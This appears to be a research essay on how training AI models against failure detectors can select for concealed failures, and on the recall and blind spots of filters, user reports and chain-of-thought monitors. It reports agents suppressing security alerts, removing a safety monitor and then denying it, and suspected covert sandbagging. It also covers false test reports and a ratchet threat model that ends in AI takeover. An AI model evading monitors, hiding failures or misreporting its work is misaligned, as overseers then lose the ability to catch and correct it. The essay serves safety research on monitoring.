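| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 49.1% | under 0.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

Light pressure cuts failures by almost three-quarters, because open failures quickly become less common while concealed ones are still rare. Under heavy pressure, nearly every session is a failure. Yet the detector catches a failure in 2.0% of sessions at *t* = 15, the same rate as at *t* = 2, where only 2.7% of sessions are failures.

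Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, describes the same sequence when discussing OpenAI's monitoring experiments. The model is first caught cheating, then learns to avoid this by not cheating, and learns to fool the monitor only under much more pressure. In his account, fooling the monitor earns more reward but is harder to discover. *CoT Monitoring* reports a benefit at low pressure and hidden cheating at high pressure.

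The pressure needed for concealed failures to match honest work grows slowly as concealment becomes rarer at the start. If the agent initially conceals a failure in one session in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the required pressure rises only from about 9 to about 27. But the formula assumes that training weighs every possible attempt. At the one-in-a-billion rate, a real run of a million attempts would probably contain no concealed failures, so training would have none to reinforce.

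This is a real obstacle to evasion when honest and concealed behaviour are far apart, but a weaker one when there are steps in between. An agent that writes that it will just report a pass may, instead of going completely silent, write that the suite is slow and move on. This was the partly visible kind of failure in the earlier example, with a recall of 40%. If that kind gains 0.9, its net reward is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is better than honest work. Half the failures in that example were of this kind, so it would come up often in training. From there, each vaguer wording draws slightly fewer flags than the last.

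### What a fixed log can teach

Supervised fine-tuning on corrected traces removes the direct incentive to hide failures, because the detector plays no part in the training loss and training never scores the agent's own attempts.

A narrow fix is more likely, because nearly all the labelled failures in the worked example were open or partly visible. Whether correcting those also helps with concealed failures depends on how well the training generalises. Yudkowsky expects little generalisation in a related case, where developers provoke an AI into a small-scale version of a takeover attempt and train that behaviour away. He expects this to produce incoherent local patches that would break in a far more capable system. His prediction is about superintelligence, so it is only a loose guide to coding agents.

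Training on a fixed log can still teach concealment if the log contains examples of it. If an editor deletes the incriminating line from a trace but leaves the false report, the edited trace demonstrates a concealed failure. Preference pairs have a similar weakness, since an undetected lie is usually the preferred response in Cundy and Gleave's scheme.

Discarding the flagged traces and imitating the rest is safer than it looks. With the earlier detector, 98% of concealed failures pass the filter, compared with 99.5% of honest sessions, so each round of filtering alone would make concealed failures slightly rarer. They would eventually make up most of the remaining failures without becoming more common in the traffic, which is again a narrow fix.

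### What changes when the rounds repeat

Besides filtering, developers also train models between safety updates to complete tasks and please users, which may reward convincing false reports. Suppose each round has two steps. The developer first discards flagged traces and trains on the rest. Training for task success then multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of session by exp(its gain), a factor of about 2.7 for open failures, 2.2 for concealed ones and 1 for honest work.

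Starting from the same mix as before, failures fall from 10% of sessions to 1.3% after two rounds, then rise to 11% after six and 56% after nine, almost all of them concealed. The detector catches a failure in 8.9% of sessions at the start but in only 0.2% after six rounds. Each log was fixed when the developer used it, so each update was off-policy. The selection came from deploying the updated model, collecting its traces and filtering again.

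The filter did prevent many failures, since with task training alone they would have occurred in 98% of sessions after six rounds. But nearly all of those failures would have been open, and a developer who saw them would presumably have changed the reward. With the filter, the developer sees a falling number of flags and has little reason to intervene.

*Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* compares this to natural selection. In its thought experiment, a robot monitors activity in the human amygdala, a brain region involved in anger. Whenever the population passes one million, the robot kills the half with the highest readings. People become less angry for a while, but over many generations anger moves to a part of the brain the robot does not measure. If the robot did this once and evolution then stopped, people really would be less angry, because amygdala activity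 still tracked anger when the robot measured it.

The essay therefore recommends that a developer train against a detector only after all capabilities training has ended, evaluate the version from before that step, and make that earlier version equally available. It also criticizes companies for often training a model to be harmless first and then continuing with reinforcement learning for capabilities. The first recommendation is hard to follow when a company builds each release on the last, because the final step for one model is then an early step for the next. Also, an update made up of thousands of reinforcement learning steps against the detector is not a single selection, so the analogy fits one pass over a fixed log much better.

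In a more alarming version of the argument, the model plans ahead. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* calls this a ratchet and credits it to an earlier essay known as *Without Specific Countermeasures*. In that essay, an imaginary AI called Alex sometimes subverts its developers to get more reward, for instance by disabling monitoring to hide flaws in its work. The developers catch and penalise some of this. Each round makes Alex more patient and more careful about what they could plausibly catch, until they observe no misbehaviour. The essay's *Appendices* predict that an AI takeover would eventually follow even if developers tested for unintended behaviour and trained it away, unless they switched to a different strategy. This version needs much stronger assumptions than the calculation above, which involves no planning. It also adds a mechanism, because a model that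 understands its detectors could produce concealed failures deliberately rather than only by chance.

Selection can also occur when developers leave the monitor out of the reward. If they use it to find bugs in the training tasks and fix only those, the model can still exploit the bugs the monitor misses. *CoT Monitoring* raises this as a possible "very slight evolutionary pressure" but says its researchers had not found evidence of it. Mowshowitz is more worried, and thinks any use of the monitor's findings that affects a model puts some pressure on its reasoning.

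### Rejecting models instead of penalising them

A developer can also use a detector as a final test. Matt MacDermott constructed an example, discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, to show how different this is from training against the detector. In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended for the right reasons. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass.

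Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and throws away the models that fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of all models pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

The developer could instead train a single model with a penalty for failing the test. If the model was going to be misaligned, training can make the small change it needs to pass. The model passes either way, and the probability that it is aligned may be no higher than the original 10%. MacDermott presents that figure as a plausible guess, because nobody can be sure what path training would take, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

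MacDermott concedes that the advantage shrinks if the test is weak or aligned models are very rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, rejecting failures raises the probability of getting an aligned model from 1% to about 2%. Several independent tests would help. A model that passed two tests of the original quality would have a 90% chance of being aligned, and getting one would take about eleven attempts.

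The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so the resulting model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. A pass on the first attempt would still be good evidence, raising that chance to 50%, but a pass after a long series of failures would not. Ideas from the same research community that use similar methods are unlikely to be fully independent.

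A published reply to MacDermott argues that he overdraws the contrast between training and testing. In terms of odds,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training against the test pushes the last fraction towards 1, because misaligned models learn to pass too. But it may also improve the odds of alignment before the test, if it steers some models towards alignment while they are still too weak to fake it. Whether training is the better choice depends on the product of these odds and the fraction. With MacDermott's original figures, training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50% to be better. With the weak test, it would only have to raise the share from 1% to above 2%. A developer therefore risks least by training against a detector that is a weak test.

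Testing is also less separate from training in practice than in the example. Developers usually look at which models failed, work out why and adjust the next attempt, rather than drawing ideas blindly from a list, so the test gradually shapes the models it is meant to evaluate. MacDermott accepts this, but thinks ordinary development is still much closer to random search than to gradient descent. When models are very expensive to train, few companies would be willing to discard five before releasing one.

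### Which detectors to hold back

All this depends on having a detector that still works after training. Mowshowitz wants developers to train only on a model's output, never on the method that produced it or on any technique they use to analyse that method. He argues that developers rely on these techniques to learn that a model is misbehaving, so training on them destroys the warning where it is most needed. He adds that developers have a short-term incentive to do it anyway, because the model looks better at once, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people.

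This rule would greatly restrict how a developer could use a failure-labelled log. The developer could penalise a test report because the agent's command record contradicted it, but not because a monitor had read an admission in the trace. If the monitor only selected which sessions someone checked against the command record, the label would be based on conduct, but the selection would still depend on what the agent wrote. The rule might also give less protection than intended because, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training against a monitor that sees only outputs can also make the reasoning less revealing.

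Nanda objects to treating the boundary as a matter of principle. He argues that all training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and that whether reasoning or internal activations are worse stand-ins than outputs is an empirical question. They may be better for some purposes, such as training a model to act for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. On his account, a detector only has to be harder to fool than honest behaviour is to learn. In the three-option model, that means making concealment harder than honesty.

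He does worry about detectors that developers keep updating. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably train a new probe that works. But if the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, training pushes the model toward internal states that no such probe can read. He adds that, unfortunately, regular retraining would probably also make the method more effective. Retraining a monitor on each new batch of flagged traces may involve a similar tradeoff.

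Commenting on Nanda's essay, Bronson Schoen argued that the boundary has a practical purpose. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, there may be nothing left to check. Schoen also objected that companies tend to adopt a useful technique and keep it until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda replied that training might defeat simple probes while more complex ones still work, because activations are not a single signal that either works or fails.

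*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on some detectors and keeping others for evaluation, with the detectors chosen so that the easiest way to fool one would trigger another. It also favours responses that are more targeted than a penalty. For example, a language model could describe a detected failure in general terms, and the developer could turn the description into a principle and train the model to reason from it. The essay accepts that simply penalising failures in the reasoning is more likely to hide misbehaviour than to produce robust alignment, so its position on using flags as penalties is closer to Mowshowitz's than its title suggests.

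The two sides differ more over whether a held-back detector is necessary. According to the essay, training on every available detector might plausibly work if they were diverse enough, because fooling all of them at once might be harder than behaving well. In the discussion below it, Kokotajlo insisted on keeping at least one test that developers never train on, and never training on anything remotely similar to it. Kokotajlo's position is stronger, because developers need a signal from outside the set of detectors to check whether training on that set produced honesty rather than evasion.

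It is hard to say what counts as "similar" in Kokotajlo's condition. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* distinguishes two ways detectors can be related. They may share blind spots from the start, or training against one may degrade the other. The paper suggests that different monitors of the reasoning trace are more closely related than different probes. If a computation moves out of the trace, no monitor that reads the trace can find it. In the test-report example, a second monitor from another company would be a poor one to hold back, because an agent that omits the skipped tests evades both. A comparison with the command record would still work, as long as neither it nor anything derived from it had contributed labels to the log.

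Deciding to hold a detector back does not guarantee that it stays held back. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can unintentionally put pressure on held-back signals in many ways, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them.

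## What filters, user reports and monitors catch and miss

The list of commands a model ran exposes a false test report, but few failures leave such a convenient record. To find the others, developers rely mainly on automatic classifiers, user complaints, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Each misses different failures, and some failures escape all three.

### Filters and classifiers

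A content filter checks a prompt or an answer for forbidden material, such as instructions for making a weapon. Because the text itself is the failure, the filter's designers can write thousands of test cases and measure recall on them. Measuring recall in live traffic is much harder, especially when failures are rare.

Suppose a classifier reads 10 million transcripts, of which 100 contain a certain kind of failure. The developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the transcripts. Reviewers read the 10,000 flagged transcripts and find 60 real failures, so they know that 0.6% of the flags are correct. To calculate recall, they would also need to know how many failures the classifier missed. The other 40 are scattered among 9.99 million unflagged transcripts, at a rate of about one in 250,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these at random would almost certainly find no failures. For a 95% chance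 of finding one, they would have to read about 750,000.

Developers therefore use failures from other sources to estimate recall. Some come from real use, but people have already recognised these, so they are probably easier to catch than the average failure. Researchers can also build scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, although contrived scenarios may produce behaviour unlike that in ordinary work. They can also generate examples of any kind of failure by instructing a model to misbehave and then deleting the instruction from the transcript, but models given such instructions tend to announce what they are doing. High recall on these transcripts is mostly evidence that a classifier can catch failures the model openly describes.

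Classifiers for intentional misconduct face a further problem, because a transcript often doesn't show what the model knew. In the silent session of the earlier example, the command record proves that the test report was false but doesn't show whether the agent lied or mistook an old test run for a new one. Two careful labellers could disagree, with no way to tell who was right. In the other session, they would agree at once because the agent wrote that it would just report a pass. A test set of cases on which labellers agree will therefore consist largely of failures where the agent stated its intent in the trace.

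The usual way to test a safety measure, having a team attack it, works poorly here. If the team edits a transcript until the classifier passes it, they will remove the confession first. Often a human couldn't confidently call the remaining transcript intentional misconduct either, so it is unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake.

Labelling conduct alone avoids the problem, but lies and honest mistakes then get the same label.

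### User reports

Users see the final answer and its consequences, and usually little or none of the reasoning. For a complaint to reach the developer, the user must notice the failure, mind it, and take the trouble to report it. The recall of user reports for a given kind of failure is the product of three probabilities:

P(notices) × P(minds, having noticed) × P(reports, having minded).

The figures below are invented, with the same reporting rate throughout.

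| Failure | Notices | Minds | Reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | 100% | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Falsely reports passing tests | 40% | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Flatters the user's bad plan | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Leaves a security hole in the code | 2% | 100% | 5% | 0.1% |

If all four failures were equally common, the log would contain 45 needless refusals for every security hole. A more prominent complaint button might double the reporting rate, but it would do so in every row and leave these proportions unchanged. To change them, the developer has to change what users notice, for instance by showing the commands the agent ran next to its claim that the tests passed.

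Complaints also include false positives. A user who wanted help with something dangerous may object to a refusal that was correct.

A well-known real case matches the row on flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published that May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

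Users who tried the new version before its general release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the version anyway.

A flattered user who clicks thumbs-up labels a failure as a success, which is worse than the low recall that results when users ignore failures and leave them unlabelled. Many people complained in public within days, so users as a group could recognise the problem, even though their ratings of individual answers had been favourable.

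### Testing whether reasoning gives a failure away

A monitor that reads the reasoning trace doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem, but how much it catches depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 test environments that measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions, or both.

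Each evaluation needs a way to establish the truth independently of the monitor, and OpenAI used three. In *outcome-property* evaluations, the monitor has to predict something about the result that can be checked directly, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In *process* evaluations, the task has only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In *intervention* evaluations, the experimenters change one thing in the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence that this change altered the model's behaviour.

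The last design needs some arithmetic, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 24 of 30 attempts with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The effect of the hint is

24/30 − 6/30 = 0.6.

Dividing this by 24/30 gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about 18 of the 24 hinted answers. The hint may not have influenced the other six, in which case the monitor has nothing to find.

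The overall score, *g-mean*<sup>2</sup>, multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. A monitor with a high score can still be impractical if failures are rare. If one session in 10,000 contains a failure, the monitor that scored 0.855 would raise more than 550 flags for each failure it caught. A company would have to raise the threshold, which would make recall lower in deployment than in the evaluation.

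OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor given the model's reasoning did much better than one given only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

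The results also varied by kind of behaviour. On Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy is monitorable, OpenAI saw "very low monitorability". Sycophancy could well be common in traffic but scarce in the labelled log, since users may reward it and the reasoning may not reveal it.

Questioning the model afterwards can raise recall. The experimenters kept the original reasoning in context and asked whether the model had made meaningful use of the hint, or had done something "sketchy". This helped especially where the model had reasoned only briefly. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their reasoning. The method can be applied to stored sessions, but somebody must first choose which ones to question, and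 the results are preliminary.

### Omissions in the trace

Researchers have used hints to test *faithfulness*, or whether a trace reports what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A monitor that relied on explicit mentions would have missed most of these cases.

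But a monitor can sometimes work out what the trace omits. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, yet any monitor that knows the multiplication table can follow it. For this reason, OpenAI measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability.

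An omission from the reasoning trace matters less when the monitor has other evidence. A monitor can detect skipped tests from the list of commands the agent ran, but if the agent chooses a worse design because the user seemed fond of it, that list won't show why. An unfaithful trace does the most damage when it is the only evidence of motive. Even a faithful trace may not help, because the monitor may not understand what the model wrote.

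Guan and colleagues also found selection bias in one of OpenAI's own monitorability results. In the evaluation for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability), the score appeared to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run, as though training was making the model's reasoning less revealing.

The fall came from the choice of test problems. The researchers had kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to increase sandbagging at all. When an intervention has no real effect, chance still produces an apparent increase about half the time. On those problems the model had just got some answers wrong, so its reasoning contained no sandbagging to find, and this lowered the monitor's score. As training went on, the real effect shrank towards zero and such problems came to make up most of the test set.

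The researchers now split the 30 attempts in each condition at random. They use 18 to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so lucky results in the first group can't inflate the score. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the problems pass this check, and the researchers no longer treat the score as reliable. The correction removes the evidence that monitorability fell, but too few cases remain to tell whether it held up.

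Any detector will become harder to evaluate as models improve. OpenAI notes that better-aligned models misbehave less often in tests, which leaves fewer examples for measuring recall. It also warns that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that the results may not carry over to real use.

### Monitorability can fall between models

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitorability changed little over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and rose in their early steps. It called these "only two datapoints" and said much larger runs might still reduce monitorability. OpenAI says it tries not to put strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, so the finding doesn't cover penalties like those *CoT Monitoring* tested.

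By September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean half as many failures or half the recall. Because monitorability reportedly fell, it is unsafe to assume that recall stayed the same.

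OpenAI takes the fall in flags as evidence of better alignment and cites other evaluations in which Astra respected security boundaries more reliably. The evaluations that score the model's actions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on what it writes in its reasoning, but they could still mislead if the model behaved differently under test. Transformer, a news outlet, quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked, though this is his suspicion rather than a measured result.

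### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

Evaluations measure recall on prepared cases. In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from real work, using a monitor that reviews its employees' use of coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole session, including the reasoning and tool calls. It covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered one at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

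Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so fewer than 1,000 were genuine failures. A training set drawn from all of these alerts would partly reflect what the testers thought to try.

The lack of top-level alerts is good evidence against frequent, open scheming. It says much less about the concealed kind. If *K* such failures occur and the monitor catches each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of no alert at all is

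(1 − *r*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

A monitor with 90% recall would have a 1% chance of missing both of two failures. With the 2% recall assumed earlier for concealed failures, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no alert after 34 failures, and it would take about 150 failures to reduce that chance to 5%. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of scheming at all, it would produce no alert however many cases occurred.

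Low recall is more likely at the top level because an alert for coherent scheming requires evidence of a plan, and a model that planned well would have reason to leave as little evidence as possible. OpenAI staff have replied that current models seem to have little control over what they write in their reasoning, so the monitor should detect them considering an attack before they become good at hiding one, though this argument has been weaker since Astra.

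OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. How much this proves depends partly on the number of reports. If the monitor caught ten out of ten, its true recall on such cases could plausibly be as low as 74%, but if it caught a hundred out of a hundred, the lowest plausible recall would be about 97%.

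It also depends on whether employees notice the same failures as the monitor. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 300 open failures, 500 partly visible ones and 200 concealed ones, users report 30 of the open failures, 10 of the partly visible ones and none of the concealed ones. The monitor catches 90% of open failures and 40% of partly visible ones, so it would also catch about 27 of the reported open failures and 4 of the reported partly visible ones. A developer would see that the monitor had caught 31 of the 40 reported failures and might conclude that its recall was 78%, when it is actually 47%. The developer would then estimate about 610 failures in all, when there are 1,000.

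Less than 0.1% of the internal coding traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, was not monitored. If there were 20 million sessions in total, up to 20,000 could have gone unmonitored. Sessions in unusual set-ups may also fail in unusual ways, so the developer can't assume that they resemble the monitored ones.

Coverage is less complete for OpenAI's customers. According to the company's documentation, its misalignment monitoring covers requests made through its Responses API, although for some of them it can't automatically stop the conversation. It doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks apply to them. If a model fails in the same way through both APIs, this monitor can label only the Responses API failure. OpenAI also tells developers that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

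### What sampling and second checks remove

Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Claude shows how sampling and filtering can reduce recall before a person reads anything. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the details from a report the company published in August. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and it covers the most common agent set-ups without sampling. Another also reads the prompts, but covers only 25% of the steps where a tool call might have a significant effect. For much other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sampling rate is 0.2%. A second stage then filters the flags, and researchers review around 50 sessions a week by hand.

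The second stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

These losses multiply. Suppose that only the monitor that sees prompts can recognise a certain failure, that it does so 80% of the time, and that the second stage keeps 40% of what it finds. At a sampling rate of 25%, the share of such failures that survives is

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 8%.

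At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance that a failure reaches a reviewer is 0.064%. The same failure would be 125 times as likely to reach a reviewer from one part of the company's traffic as from the other.

Random sampling is the easiest of these losses to correct, because Anthropic knows the rates and can reweight the surviving cases. Losses at the second stage are harder to correct. Mowshowitz thinks they would probably be tolerable if they were random, since enough cases would get through to reveal a recurrent problem. He worries that they follow a pattern, which would remove some kinds of failure almost entirely. The monitors also skip any step without a tool call, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous, so they could miss a model's attempt to persuade a user.

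Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's assumption that it would notice serious misbehaviour. During one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. He says Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

### Alerts and records that disappear

Agents can also weaken the monitors themselves. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had done this during ordinary coding work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts on 3 October. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly denied removing it.

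Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* explains that in the first of these two cases, the monitor kept recording its findings but no person received an alert. Someone who later searched the records could still find and label the failures. In the second, the migrated code no longer had a monitor, so there would be no findings to search. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent that was still monitored launched a new deployment without monitoring.

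Neither incident received the top severity rating, and no automatic safeguard stopped either run. A count of top-level alerts would therefore have included neither incident, even though agents had interfered with the system that produces alerts.

These sessions are also hard to label by intent. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and plans experiments to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it. A developer who trained on these sessions now would have to choose a correction without knowing which problem the models have.

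Because of a mistake by Anthropic, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations in its contractor feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the company's August report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

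During those eleven months, this traffic would have added no biological-weapons flags to a failure-labelled log, and someone reading the log could have taken their absence for good conduct. Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look again. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

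This makes widespread, obvious misuse unlikely. But a search by a single detector can't rule out cases that the detector failed to recognise, and staff checked only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had already flagged. Anthropic concluded that the discovery raised the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

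## Flagged traces compared with random samples of real traffic

A random sample of traffic can include failures that no detector flagged, but a human or automated reviewer will still miss any failure it can't recognise.

### Forecasting failures from a random sample

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared a random sample of real conversations with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused failures before. They tested which better predicted how three new models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release.

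For the random sample, the researchers drew user messages uniformly from conversations with an earlier model. They kept each conversation up to the chosen message, deleted the rest and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies in each category was the forecast of its rate after release. To check the forecasts, GPT-5 Thinking also graded real conversations with the released models, about 700,000 for GPT-5.4 and 200,000 for each earlier model.

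The rival forecast was based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. If the new model failed on more of these prompts than the old one, the forecast was a rise. The prompts cover only nine categories, all types of forbidden content, so the three releases gave 27 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Random sample right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
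| The same, leaving out extremism | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The random sample did much better than Challenging Prompts on large changes, but neither method did much better than a coin toss on small ones. Three of the six errors that Challenging Prompts made on large changes concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so each forecast was a tie, which counted as wrong. Yet extremist content in real traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Prompts that an older model had failed on apparently no longer showed how newer models failed.

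Outside extremism, the two methods disagreed about only two of the large changes, both in help with violent wrongdoing. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, such help fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The random sample indicated a fall, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The result favours random sampling, but it is based on few cases.

Challenging Prompts are also a poor guide to how common each failure is. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real traffic, forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as forbidden violence. The researchers therefore had to convert the failure rates before they could use them as forecasts. For each category they fitted the line

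log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*,

where *x* is a model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and *q* is its rate in real traffic. They had only three earlier models from which to estimate the two unknowns, *α* and *β*. For GPT-5.4, the random sample gave the better forecast in six of nine categories. In one of these, help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had failed on none of the Challenging Prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The random sample predicted 12.0, and the real figure was 11.4. The overall advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

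### Where the random sample failed

On average, forecasts from the random sample scored no better than the simplest forecast, which was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The random sample gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories. Many rates hardly changed, which made the simple forecast hard to improve on. The random sample was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9, but a developer doesn't know before a release which categories will change.

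The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real traffic. Because these prompts matched real use, any large remaining error had to come from the artificial set-up in which the model answered them. That set-up explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

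Random samples can also expose failures that nobody has labelled yet. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4 they found no new kind of misconduct, and concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. If the search had only a 2% chance of detecting each case, it would miss all ten 82% of the time.

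A difference between two samples may also partly reflect when the developer took them. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions.

### Prompts are not labels

Challenging Prompts is a set of prompts, whereas a failure-labelled log contains the model's reasoning and actions in response. The study therefore shows that situations in which one model failed are a poor guide to how later models will fail. It doesn't measure how the mix of labelled traces differs from the mix of all failures. To measure that, a developer would have to grade a random sample of old traffic and check which of its failures the ordinary detectors had flagged.

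The graders are a more serious limitation, because the same graders produced both the random-sample forecasts and the measured rates used to judge both methods. If they recognise only 2% of some kind of failure, the forecast and the measured rate will both be about 2% of the true rate, and they will still agree.

A change in recall could reverse the apparent trend. Suppose false test reports rise from 100 to 150 per 100,000 replies while the graders' recall for them falls from 40% to 20%. The measured rate falls from 40 to 30, so a forecast of fewer false reports counts as correct.

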